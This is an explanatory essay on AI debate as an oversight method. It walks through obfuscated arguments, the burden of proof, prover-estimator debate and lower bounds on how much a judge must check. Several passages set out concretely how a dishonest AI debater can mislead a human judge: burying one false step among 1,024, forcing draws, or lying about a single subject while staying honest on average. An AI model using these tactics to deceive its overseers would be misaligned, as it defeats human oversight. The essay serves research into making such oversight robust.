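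Some errors are unavoidable. Suppose the employer wants only workers who did well in both jobs, but she can check only one job. One worker did well in both, another only in the first job, and a third only in the second. The last two can say whatever the good worker says. If the employer then checks the first job, the worker who did well only in that job passes, and the same is true of the second job. She can stop both only by rejecting the good worker too. Under any rule, the probabilities of error for these three workers therefore add up to at least 1.

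Random checks can help when neither fact means much by itself. Suppose a judge should release a suspect only if two witnesses gave conflicting accounts, but he can question only one of them. Each witness gave one of ten accounts, and all 100 combinations are equally likely. The judge asks the suspect's lawyer to state both accounts, then tosses a coin to decide which one to check. If the accounts conflict, the lawyer can tell the truth and the suspect is released. In the ten combinations where they agree, the lawyer has to lie about one account, and half the time the judge checks the other. The judge therefore decides wrongly in five of the 100 combinations on average, compared with nine under the best rule without a coin.

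Glazer and Rubinstein show that with two facts, the judge never needs to randomize with anything more complicated than a fair coin, and the best rule has an error rate of at most one third. The coin is useful because the lawyer must commit to both claims before learning which one the judge will check. Randomizing doesn't help the judge if the speaker chooses which evidence to show, as in the 2006 model. A debate designer who wants random checks should therefore make the debaters state their claims first. Protocols that examine one branch of an argument also rely on early commitment, but the opponent usually picks the branch.

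### False claims and limited debaters

The five-fact model's main omission is lying, so it can't test Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But Glazer and Rubinstein mention a variant in which Alice can make claims without proving them. She lists three facts that she says favor her, and Bob wins if and only if he shows that one of them favors him. Under this rule, the judge makes no errors and never has to check more than one fact. Alice can lie, but she gains nothing by it if Bob is fully informed.

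They also found an error-free rule that involves no lies and lets Alice concede a fact. If she has only facts 2, 3 and 5, she concedes fact 1, and Bob then has to show 2, 3 or 5, which he can't do. A protocol that automatically punishes concessions would rule out this rule.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, also exclude lies from their model, arguing that lying wouldn't help a debater if the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check and punish it. Their judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores the debater's reasons for choosing it. If each debater can show N facts, the truth wins whenever the answer depends on at most N facts. With one more relevant fact, the verdict can be completely wrong. For example, a debater who truthfully claims that 20 conditions all hold may have to show all 20, while the opponent only has to avoid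 revealing facts that support the claim. A burden of reply would fix this, since the judge could ask the opponent to show one condition that fails.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest reversing the order of speakers to test whether a debate can be trusted. If the order makes a large difference to the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. This test works well in the five-fact example. If a second judge applies the three-error rule with Bob going first, the two judges disagree in six states and are both right in the other 26, so every error shows up as a disagreement. Neither judge has to read more than two facts.

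In later work, Glazer and Rubinstein allow lies that nobody can check but assume that the liar has limited skill. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (2012) begins with a man at a full bar in Tel Aviv. He learned which lie to tell when the hostess said that she could admit only people meeting a friend inside. *Complex Questionnaires* (2014) shows that a sufficiently complicated questionnaire can almost eliminate successful cheating if there are many acceptable profiles, but the result assumes that cheats notice only simple patterns in the accepted answers and can't copy a whole answer. That is a poor assumption for AI debaters trained on thousands of verdicts, so a designer shouldn't count on a complicated rule to stop them from lying.

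Even the error-free rule can make errors if Bob lacks the computing power to tell which of Alice's three claims is false. If he overlooks each false claim 20% of the time, independently of the others, the rule makes about 2.2 errors over the 32 states. If he overlooks 40%, it makes about 4.9, more than if Alice spoke alone and showed two facts from the same group. If he can never find a false claim, Alice wins in every state, including the 16 where she is wrong.

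## Who wins an AI debate when nobody can find the flaw?

Under Glazer and Rubinstein's error-free rule, Bob wins by disproving one of Alice's claims, so the rule works only if he knows which claim is false. The early protocols for AI debate have the same weakness, because Alice wins if Bob can't find the false claim.

### How early protocols put the burden on the challenger

In recursive debate, Alice breaks her claim into parts and gives an answer for each. Bob picks a part to contest, Alice breaks that part down, and they continue until the disputed part is small enough for the judge to check. The judge's ruling on that part decides the whole debate. In the prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues describe, for example, Bob picks the half of the range that Alice has miscounted.

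*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that recursion is attractive because it shortens what a debater has to write. Suppose an AI system's argument has 1,000 steps, and justifying each step to a person takes another 1,000. Writing out the whole argument for a person would take a million steps. If Bob contests one of the original steps and Alice justifies only that one, she writes about 2,000.

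In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out every step, and Bob has to point to a wrong one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice follows a plan that excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and she records each decision along with the text that supports it. Bob names one decision he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that decision, and Alice wins if it is right.

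People may disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so one version of the protocol has Alice predict their answers. If she says 75% of people would find a flaw in a study and Bob objects, human raters examine the study. Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 75%. After training, people stop judging the debates, and users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob doesn't point out a mistake.

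An honest debater can win under these rules even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but the protocol doesn't work for arguments that are too long to write out.

The same burden appeared in debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that their team at OpenAI ran in late 2019. Two people who understood a physics puzzle argued in front of a judge who didn't. One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

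In each round, both debaters made a short argument of two to four claims and objected to the other's argument. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it, and one of the challenged objections became the subject of the next round. If a debater couldn't show a flaw in the other's argument, the team assumed the argument was correct. Under this unrefuted-argument rule, the challenger has the burden of production and acceptance is the default verdict.

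The team was less sure what a judge should conclude when a debater conceded an objection. It told judges to assume they would probably have found the objection valid, but doubted that this was right. Suppose an honest debater expects to win 90% of the time if she concedes a bad objection, and 85% if that objection decides the whole debate. She does better by conceding, but the judge then treats the bad objection as probably valid.

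### Arguments that are wrong somewhere

In the prime-counting debate, Bob knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count exactly only over short ranges and must estimate the count over longer ones. Suppose both happen to know the true total for a long range, and Alice overstates it by 8. She estimates the count for each half, then adjusts both estimates slightly so they add up to her false total.

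Bob can see that the total is wrong, but both halves look plausible, so he has to guess which one to contest. On average, the half he picks contains half the error. After ten rounds, the expected error in the remaining range is 8/1,024, or less than 0.01. If the estimates were good, Alice's count for that range is very probably right, so she wins.

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. In their RSA-2048 example, Alice splits the possible factors of a 617-digit composite number into two ranges and claims that neither contains an actual factor. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains that she can keep splitting whichever range Bob picks.

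Bob can't factor RSA-2048, so he has to guess. When only one candidate is left, the probability that it is a factor is less than 1 in 10^600. The judge finds that it doesn't divide RSA-2048 and rules for Alice. Bob knew she was wrong and could have proved it with a primality test, but he loses because the rule requires him to say where her argument fails.

Barnes and Christiano also give a method from formal logic for defending any false conclusion. Alice picks a statement, A, that both debaters consider 50% likely. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is her conclusion. Because her conclusion is false, exactly one of these claims is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true, but neither debater knows which.

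Alice can split each claim again in a similar way, using a new statement each time, and exactly one claim will still be false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, each about 99.9% likely to be true. In an ordinary debate, she would choose relevant-sounding claims that are probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. By repeating this many times, she collects enough false assumptions to support almost any answer.

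Barnes and colleagues describe how Barnes argued both sides of a question about whether one of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe squirted farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

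The team wanted the judge to decide each debate on one small claim, because it expected this to work better on subjects the judge doesn't understand. A judge who favored the perpetual motion argument because it seemed more convincing would instead have been comparing the overall strength of two large arguments.

It is unclear how common the problem is. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. But Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that the team had not robustly shown this by experiment. The researchers had written several of these arguments and judged from them that a debater could get good at producing more.

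The theorem that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters can run only reasonably quick computations, a judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also toss coins. In practice, the argument has to be short enough for the debaters to write out in full.

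### Reversing the default

Suppose the designer changes the default verdict so that an argument fails unless Alice shows that all of it is right. Her false argument with 1,024 steps now loses, as it should. But suppose in the next debate she has a true argument of the same length, and Bob is dishonest. He says it must be wrong somewhere, although he can't tell where. The judge doesn't have time to check every step, so Alice loses again.

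| | One of Alice's 1,024 steps is false | All of Alice's steps are true |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's position | A mistake is very unlikely | A mistake is very unlikely |
| Bob's position | There is a mistake, but he can't find it | There is a mistake, but he can't find it |
| A step the judge checks at random | True 1,023 times out of 1,024 | Always true |
| Verdict if Bob has to find the mistake | Almost always a false acceptance | Correct acceptance |
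| Verdict if Alice has to rule out a mistake | Correct rejection | False rejection |

The debaters say the same things whether the argument is sound or has a flaw nobody can find, and checking a few steps hardly helps. If the judge starts at 50% and ten randomly chosen steps are all true, the probability that the whole argument is sound rises only to 50.2%. Training could make either kind of error more common, because debaters would learn to write long, flawed arguments if the judge accepted by default and to deny everything if the judge rejected by default.

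A better way of choosing steps wouldn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound for when human judgment is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn whether a step is true is to get a judgment on it. Suppose the judge wants to be right at least 90% of the time, whether or not the argument contains a mistake. If the conclusion needs all 1,024 steps, Bob and the judge must get judgments on at least 820 of them, even if Bob is honest. Barnes and Christiano observe that anyone who can do this much checking doesn't need a complicated debate. The debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

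Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that might identify a dishonest argument. A dishonest debater's argument seldom matches the reasons that led it to its answer, but an honest debater's argument may not match its reasons either. Experts often reach conclusions through intuitions that a layperson doesn't share, and have to construct a different argument for the judge. Obfuscated arguments are also long and depend on many separate claims, but the same is true of many honest ones. An experienced physicist might sense that an argument approaches a problem in a suspicious way but be unable to justify that feeling to the judge.

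Another idea is to test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the factoring debate, Bob could multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a range that contains one of them. If the copy said no, Bob would have caught it in a false claim. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calls these trapdoor questions. They work only if Bob can write questions whose answers he knows and Alice can't tell those questions apart from the real ones. Bob can't do this for some cryptographic puzzles, because making a puzzle with a known solution is too hard.

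If these debates counted as draws, a dishonest debater could try to force one. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about this as much as about the dishonest debater winning, because a method that always produced draws would be unusable. The later prover-estimator protocol instead rejects arguments by default, so it also rejects some true ones.

### Twenty steps at 96%

Legal scholars call a related problem the conjunction puzzle. In Allen and Stein's contract case, a plaintiff could prove each of her two points to the required standard and still lose. The puzzle matters more in debate, where an argument can have many more parts.

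If an argument needs twenty independent steps and the judge is 96% sure of each, the probability that all twenty are true is about 44%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. The judge would have to be about 99.5% sure of each step to be 90% sure of them all.

The judge can miss this in a recursive debate, because the judge rules only on the step where the debate ends. A judge who is 96% sure of that step is above even the 91% threshold that follows from Blackstone's ratio, although the argument as a whole is more likely to fail than to succeed. This does no harm if Bob has picked the weakest of the twenty steps and it is true, since the others must then be true as well. If he doesn't know which step is weakest, the one he picks is just one of twenty, and the judge can't be as confident in the conclusion as in that step.

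The steps of an obfuscated argument aren't independent. Suppose exactly one of twenty steps is false and nobody knows which. Each step is then 95% likely to be true, but the probability that all of them are true is zero. With the same 95% for each step, that probability would be 36% if the steps were independent and 95% if they all rested on a single fact. The judge therefore also needs to know how the steps are related, which is what Alice and Bob disagree about.

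Barnes and Christiano let debaters state how the answers to different questions depend on one another. In the factoring debate, Bob can say there is a 50% chance that the lower range contains no factor, and that if it contains none, the upper range must contain one. This describes his knowledge accurately, but Alice can disagree, and the judge has to decide which of them to believe.

Honest arguments can also require more certainty than a person can reasonably have. When Barnes and Christiano worked out parts of two honest physics arguments, one had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written. In the final steps, the largest disagreement was between 96% and nearly 100% probability. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single final step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

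These figures come from examples, so they don't show how often a judge would need so much confidence. But judges as overconfident as the people in Carro and colleagues' experiment probably couldn't tell 96% from 99%. Barnes and Christiano add that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson who checked every step.

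Some arguments are easier to check because a few mistakes wouldn't overturn them. In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice's claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says that 66 do. If her claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has at least about a 26% chance of catching her by checking one at random. With ten random checks, his chance is at least about 95%. If she says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake could overturn it, and Bob may have to check all 50.

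### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest and never misleading. Judges could then accept as true anything both debaters agreed on, and could rule against a debater if they found compelling evidence that it had lied. The team thought looking for a lie would often be much easier than weighing the overall strength of two arguments.

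The assumption may be false, but the team's justification doesn't require it to be true. If a judge who makes this assumption prefers an honest debater to any dishonest opponent more than half the time, then honesty is the best strategy. Who wins when both debaters lie doesn't change which strategy is best.

During training, both debaters may still be dishonest. If one makes ten false claims in a debate and the other makes two, the instruction doesn't tell the judge to prefer the one who made two, so the debaters may get no reward for becoming less dishonest. Barnes and colleagues worried that this would make honest strategies hard to learn. A commenter replied that the debater who lies more often will usually be the first to get caught, which would give the debaters a reason to improve. But the commenter thought this depended a lot on how judges treat false statements about irrelevant points.

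The assumption doesn't help against obfuscated arguments, since an honest debater can truthfully say that there is a mistake somewhere but that it can't find it. The assumption could even do harm. If Alice asks Bob about any one of her 1,024 steps, he has to admit that the step is about 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who treated this as agreement would accept all 1,024 steps, and with them the false conclusion. This is the same mistake as concluding that a long book contains no errors because its author stands by every sentence, when most authors would expect an error somewhere.

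### A policy that a person could follow

People also have to be able to follow a judging policy, whether the debaters are untrained or skilled. A 2020 forum discussion used the example of a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and has to decide which debater has the right total for a long list.

The simplest policy is for the judge to side with whoever seems more likely to be right. To make the total checkable, the debaters would have to split the list and state subtotals, as in the prime-counting debate. But the judge has no reason to believe subtotals from untrained debaters, so stating them doesn't help anyone win, and the debaters don't learn to do it. Once the debaters are skilled, the one who answers first may be right nearly every time, and the judge may then believe that debater and stop paying attention to rebuttals.

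A judge could instead accept every claim that nobody has refuted, as judges do in high school debating. This gives debaters a reason to answer each other, but it also favors whoever speaks last, because nobody can reply to their claims.

Christiano suggested that the judge's trust should depend on how much time is left. If there is no time for another challenge, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. If there is time and neither debater uses it, the judge assumes that both could have defended their claims in a slightly shorter debate. In the addition example, the judge can check a sum of two numbers directly, and can then trust an unchallenged sum of four because the opponent could have exposed a mistake by contesting one of the pairs. The same reasoning extends to eight numbers and eventually to the whole list.

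He acknowledged that this assumption would be false early in training. Even at the end of training, a debater's silence would show only that it didn't expect to gain much from a challenge. His team was giving judges simpler instructions, asking them to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable.

Christiano's policy suits the addition example because a skilled debater can recompute every subtotal and knows which one to contest. In the 1,024-step argument, Alice could successfully defend almost any step that Bob chose. A judge who followed the policy correctly would therefore accept her false conclusion.

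## Can moving the burden of proof stop obfuscated arguments from winning?

Obfuscated arguments can win if Bob has to find the flaw, but if Alice has to rule one out, a dishonest Bob can defeat any long argument. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed an alternative called prover-estimator debate. Bob can still say there is a mistake somewhere, but he has to express his doubts as probabilities, which Alice can challenge.

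### The rules, step by step

Alice, the prover, says whether a claim is true. Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be true. The protocol draws an answer at random using Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small opening reward if it matches hers. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
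2. She splits the claim into parts whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each part, which may depend on how the earlier parts turn out.
4. The protocol draws an answer for each part using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the claim would be true if those answers were right.
5. Alice picks one part, which becomes the claim for the next round.

If Alice said Bob's probability was too low, her reward for the round is:

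stake × (outcome − Bob's probability)

The outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true in step 4 and 0 if false. If Alice said Bob's probability was too high, she gets the negative of this amount, and if she said it was about right, she gets nothing. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last round, the judge decides whether the claim is true, and that decision replaces the random draw. The stake grows each round by a factor ρ, which measures how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors in its parts.

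Suppose Alice defends a claim that is true only if all four of its parts are true. She splits it once, in the first round, and the judge checks in the last. With ρ = 4, the opening reward is 1 point, and the stakes are 4 points in the first round and 16 in the last. If the claim is true and Bob honestly gives it a probability of 100%, Alice earns only 1 point.

Now suppose Bob gives the claim a probability of 0%. To stay consistent, he has to say that at least one part is false, but he doesn't have to say which. He gives the first part a 75% chance of being true, the second 67% if the first is true, the third 50% if the first two are true, and the fourth 0% if the first three are true. Once a part comes out false, he gives every later part 100%. Exactly one part is then false in every draw, and each part has a 75% chance of being true overall. Alice picks a part and says Bob's 75% is too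 low.

| | All four parts are true | One part is false, and nobody knows which |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's opening reward | 0 | 0 |
| First round | 0 | 0 |
| Last round, if the part is true | +4 | +4 |
| Last round, if the part is false | Can't happen | −12 |
| Alice's average total | 4 | 0 |

Bob says the same thing in both columns. When he is right, Alice can't average more than zero, even though he never finds the false part. When he is wrong, he loses 4 points for his doubts, but would have lost only 1 with an honest estimate. If he had lied about the whole claim but then admitted that all four parts were true, Alice would have collected the same 4 points in the first round, because his probabilities would have contradicted each other.

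Prover-estimator debate therefore puts the burden on Alice, who has to find an error in Bob's probabilities. If neither debater can find a flaw, Bob wins. But he can't exploit this default by doubting everything, because his doubts are claims that Alice can test.

The same method works when a claim has q parts and exactly one is false. Bob gives each part a 1/q chance of being false. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, he gives each smaller part a 1/q² chance. His estimates are always close to the truth for the part she is likely to pick, so she has little to gain.

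But the rewards can become very uneven. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,024 steps, all of them necessary, and she splits the argument into quarters five times to reach a single step. The opening reward is still 1 point, but the last stake is now 4,096. If one step is false and nobody can find it, Alice gains 4 points in 1,023 debates out of 1,024 and loses 4,092 in the other. Her average is zero, which is less than she would earn by being honest. But somebody who watched 100 of these debates would have about a 91% chance of seeing her gain 4 points every time.

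### What the protocol guarantees

The completeness guarantee applies if Alice can answer every part of her argument correctly and the argument is sturdy enough for the chosen ρ. Let d be the number of times she splits a claim, and measure rewards so that the last stake is 1. Then, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has:

Alice's expected reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

In the four-part example, this is 1/16 of the last stake, or 1 point. In the proof, Bob can repeat his lie each round until the judge exposes it, or tell the truth earlier and contradict himself. Spreading his error over more parts shrinks it by at most a factor of ρ per round. The stake grows by the same factor, so postponing the truth doesn't help him.

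The soundness guarantee says that for any strategy Alice might adopt, some Bob with comparable computing power can hold her to:

Alice's average reward < c/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here c is the share of questions Alice answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. In the four-part example, if Alice answers 80% of questions correctly, she earns at most about 0.8 points per debate, compared with 1 point if she answers them all correctly.

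Bob's task is harder when Alice has a vague idea of where the flaw is. If she knows that the second part is the most suspicious, his probabilities must reflect that, or she can exploit the difference. The proof starts with a Bob who gives every pattern of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice has a test that can tell his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them in the direction the test indicates. She runs out of useful tests after a limited number of corrections, so a fairly small program can give probabilities that she can't distinguish from the truth.

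Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The proof only shows that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find him. His program also has to represent every possible pattern of answers, so its size grows exponentially with the number of parts. There are 16 patterns for four parts and more than 10^29 for 99.

Together, the two guarantees describe what happens at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply to it. Alice has to commit first because the proof builds Bob's strategy for a particular Alice. If the conditions for completeness each fail on at most 1% of questions, and Bob's margin and the gain from switching strategies are each at most 1% of the honest reward, then Alice gives wrong answers to fewer than 5% of questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator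 Debate* recommends approaching such an equilibrium in practice by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

### Stability and the mistake in the first version

Completeness requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in their parts seldom overturn their conclusions. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the probabilities of its parts can change the probability of its conclusion by at most ρ × ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

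A claim that is true only if all four of its parts are true has ρ = 4, because Bob can deny it completely by being 25 percentage points off on each part. If the claim has 99 such parts, he can deny it by being off by about one point on each, so ρ = 99. But if a claim needs support from only a majority of 99 studies, and 66 support it, he has to be off by an average of about 26 points on those 66, which makes it about as hard to deny as a claim with four necessary parts.

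The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors in the July 2026 revision. The original definition limited Bob's error on each part given any results for the earlier parts. The corrected definition limits only his overall error on each part, so it also covers lies in which Bob claims that many parts fail together.

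Suppose Bob may be off by 10 percentage points on each of the 66 supporting studies out of the 99. At least 17 of them must be wrong to overturn the majority. If each study independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, that happens only about once in 5,000 draws. But Bob can instead say there is a 39% chance that 17 of the studies, chosen at random, are all wrong. Each study still has a 90% chance of being right, but the conclusion is now only 61% likely. The original definition overlooked lies like this, so it treated some arguments as much sturdier than they were.

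In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving illustrated a stable argument as one where 90% confidence in each part would justify, say, 95% confidence in the conclusion. Under the corrected definition, no argument can guarantee this either, because Bob can always say there is a 10% chance that all the parts are wrong together. Brown-Cohen and Irving had relied on independent evidence to make arguments stable, but they acknowledged that a judge might not be able to tell whether several pieces of evidence were independent.

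### Losing because the argument is too sensitive

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks one part at random, and the debate continues on that part until the judge checks a single claim. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her on that claim.

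Their example of the published papers shows why a random pick can work. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most papers on the subject are correct and support it, and she puts the share at two thirds. If her claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. Bob picks one of the papers that she counts in her favor, so his chance of catching her is at least:

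(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4

He doesn't need to know which papers are bad. He only needs to know how Alice's argument depends on them.

If she claims the support of only 50 papers out of 99, Bob still has to check all 50 to be sure. The table compares several versions of her claim.

| Papers Alice says support her | Fewest that must be wrong if her claim is false | ρ | Bob's chance with one random check | Papers to check for a 90% chance |
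|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% | 5 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 8 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% | 17 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 45 |

With a limit of ρ = 4, Alice could make either of the first two arguments but would lose immediately with the others. The limit works like a burden of production, because Alice has to present an argument of the right kind before the judge considers whether any part of it is true.

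Bob shouldn't always be equally likely to check every part of an argument. Suppose Alice claims that a drug's main trial was sound and that each of three smaller trials agreed. Her conclusion that the drug works needs only two of the smaller trials to agree, so it fails if the main trial was unsound or if at least two of the smaller trials disagreed. Bob should check the main trial 40% of the time and each smaller trial 20% of the time, which gives him at least a 40% chance of catching either kind of failure. If he were equally likely to check all four, he would catch an unsound main trial only 25% of the time.

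To find these chances, Bob gives each part a weight. The weights must add up to at least 1 across any set of parts whose errors would together overturn the conclusion, and Bob makes the total of all the weights as small as possible. Here, the main trial gets a weight of 1 and each smaller trial gets 1/2, for a total of 2.5. Bob divides each weight by this total, ρ, to get the chance of picking that part. Computer scientists call this minimum total the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the corrected ρ in prover-estimator debate.

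If Alice's claim is false, Bob's pick is false with probability at least 1/ρ. The same is true each time she splits a false claim, so after d splits, the judge catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three splits, this is 1/64. A designer who ran the debate 147 times would have a 90% chance of catching her at least once. If every claim had 99 parts, checking everything would take 99³ (about 970,000) judgments.

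An honest Alice with a sturdy argument never loses if the judge never makes a mistake. But if the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true statements, she has about a 77% chance of losing at least one of 147 debates. A designer could put each statement to three judges and go with the majority. If the judges' errors were independent, this would reduce her chance of a loss to about 4%. If the judges shared a bias, it would help much less.

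### Comparing the two protocols

The October protocol works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but it has stronger guarantees.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sensitivity challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the part to examine | Alice | Bob, at random |
| Protection against false claims | On average over many questions | For each question |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice going first | Dominant strategies |
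| Number of debates needed | Grows with ρ^d | Grows with ρ^d |

A guarantee that holds only on average allows a debater to lie about a few subjects. Suppose Alice answers 990 of 1,000 questions honestly and lies about the other ten, which all concern the same chemical. Her average reward can be almost as high as if she had never lied. In the October protocol, each false claim about the chemical has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of failing in each debate, however honest she is about everything else.

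A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the opponent does. In the October protocol, honesty is dominant for both debaters. Bob can work out the sampling probabilities from the structure of Alice's argument, without studying her habits. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, a strategy for Bob that beats one dishonest Alice may lose to another. Li and colleagues say that training is much more stable and tractable when the best strategies are dominant.

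Both protocols take much less work than a complete search, which checks q^d claims, only if ρ is much smaller than q, the number of parts in each split. For an argument that needs all of its parts, ρ equals q, so neither protocol does better than a complete search. Using fewer parts per split doesn't help. If Alice halves 1,024 necessary steps ten times, ρ is only 2 at each split, but ρ^d is still 2^10 = 1,024.

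No protocol can do much better. The minimum of 820 judgments for an argument with 1,024 necessary steps is one case of a general bound that Li and colleagues prove. If a judge wants an error rate of at most e on true and false claims alike, the number of judgments m must satisfy:

m ≥ (1 − 2e) × ρ^d

With ρ = 4, three splits and an error rate of 10%, that is at least 52 judgments. The October protocol's 147 is less than three times that number.

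The proof holds even when the judge has every advantage, including an honest Bob and a view of Alice's whole argument. For any way of checking a true argument with m judgments, there is a set of answers that would overturn the conclusion if they were false, and the judge examines at least one of them with probability at most m/ρ^d. If exactly those answers are made false, the debate looks the same as the one over the true argument unless the judge examines one of them. The judge therefore accepts the false conclusion about as often as the true one.

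This bound applies wherever the designer places the burden of proof. A rule can determine who loses when the judge hasn't checked enough, but it can't reduce the checking needed to tell sturdy truths from falsehoods. But the bound assumes that human judgment is a black box.

Arguments need to be sturdy even without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove Bob and have the judge question Alice directly. They object that debate relies on two equally capable AI systems, one of which tells the truth. Their method works for robust computations, whose results stay the same if a small share of the human judgments behind them change. The judge can therefore check a few of those judgments at random, much as Bob does with Alice's papers. They cite an earlier proof that without a condition like robustness, no such method can work for every computation.

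Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. That protects against mistakes by individual judges, but it doesn't make a fragile argument robust. If a conclusion needs 1,000 steps and five people judge each one, changing three of the 5,000 answers can still overturn the conclusion. That is a smaller share than one in 1,000.

They also show how special structure can get around the bound. If the judge's answers come from a database, a mathematician can extend the database into a low-degree polynomial, a relatively simple formula. The judge then needs only one query to check a computation, at least if Alice has limited computing power. Li and colleagues doubt that similar methods could work for human judgment, because a designer would essentially have to read the code that produces it.

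### True claims that lose

The drawback of these protocols is that they reject some true claims. Alice may know a claim is true and be able to answer every question about it, but have only a fragile argument for it. Prover-estimator debate then rejects the argument, because it can't distinguish fragile arguments that are true from those that are false.

Suppose 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones go to debate. For 30 of the right answers, Alice has only a fragile argument. For 20 of the wrong ones, she has an obfuscated argument that Bob can't refute. If Bob has to find the flaw, the judge accepts 20 wrong answers. If the judge instead rejects every fragile argument, the judge rejects 30 right answers. The stricter rule is better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than one and a half times as bad as rejecting a right one. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they would probably differ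 a lot between subjects.

The criminal standard of proof makes a similar tradeoff, acquitting some guilty people to convict fewer innocent ones. But it acquits when the evidence leaves jurors in doubt, while a stability requirement also rejects arguments because of how their parts fit together. An argument from 66 imperfect studies could win where a long mathematical proof loses, even if both debaters are certain of every step in the proof. A closer parallel is Chief Justice Burger's worry in *Addington* that the state might never be able to meet the criminal standard.

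There are ways to reduce this drawback. Alice needs only one sturdy argument, and she has a reason to look for it during training because fragile ones lose. In software, for example, she could write overlapping tests that together make it likely her program works, even if no single test is convincing. Researchers who combine the results of many studies already do something similar when they drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

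*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Debate would then handle only the less precise claims. This division works if fragile arguments are mostly mathematical. It doesn't help with a legal or historical argument that needs a long chain of judgments only a person can make.

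The October protocol also needs a rule for how the parts settle the claim. Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on this rule at the start and that a person can easily verify it. In their example, an assumption is justified if most published papers are correct and support it. If researchers seldom publish negative results, most published papers could support a false assumption. Alice could then win with a sturdy argument in which every part is true. Bob would have to challenge the rule before the debate began.

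### Objections from other researchers

In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She called the paper's title a bit misleading and said the protocol didn't solve the examples in her original post. A judge could always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but she had wanted a way to recognize the honest arguments among them.

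Irving agreed with her assessment. He said that experiments since the original work had been too weak to detect the problem, and that his team hoped to run more debates between people and build better datasets. The post had said that the protocol needed the stability assumption to be useful, and that it was unclear whether most questions had stable arguments.

Barnes saw two ways forward. One is that the problem may rarely arise in practice, because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a short, sturdy argument for what they know. She thought the people in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. The other is a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where to find any flaw. A mathematician may be able to see quickly whether a step in a proof is sound, even if the full proof is long and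 fragile, but a debater who splits the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ranges has no such insight.

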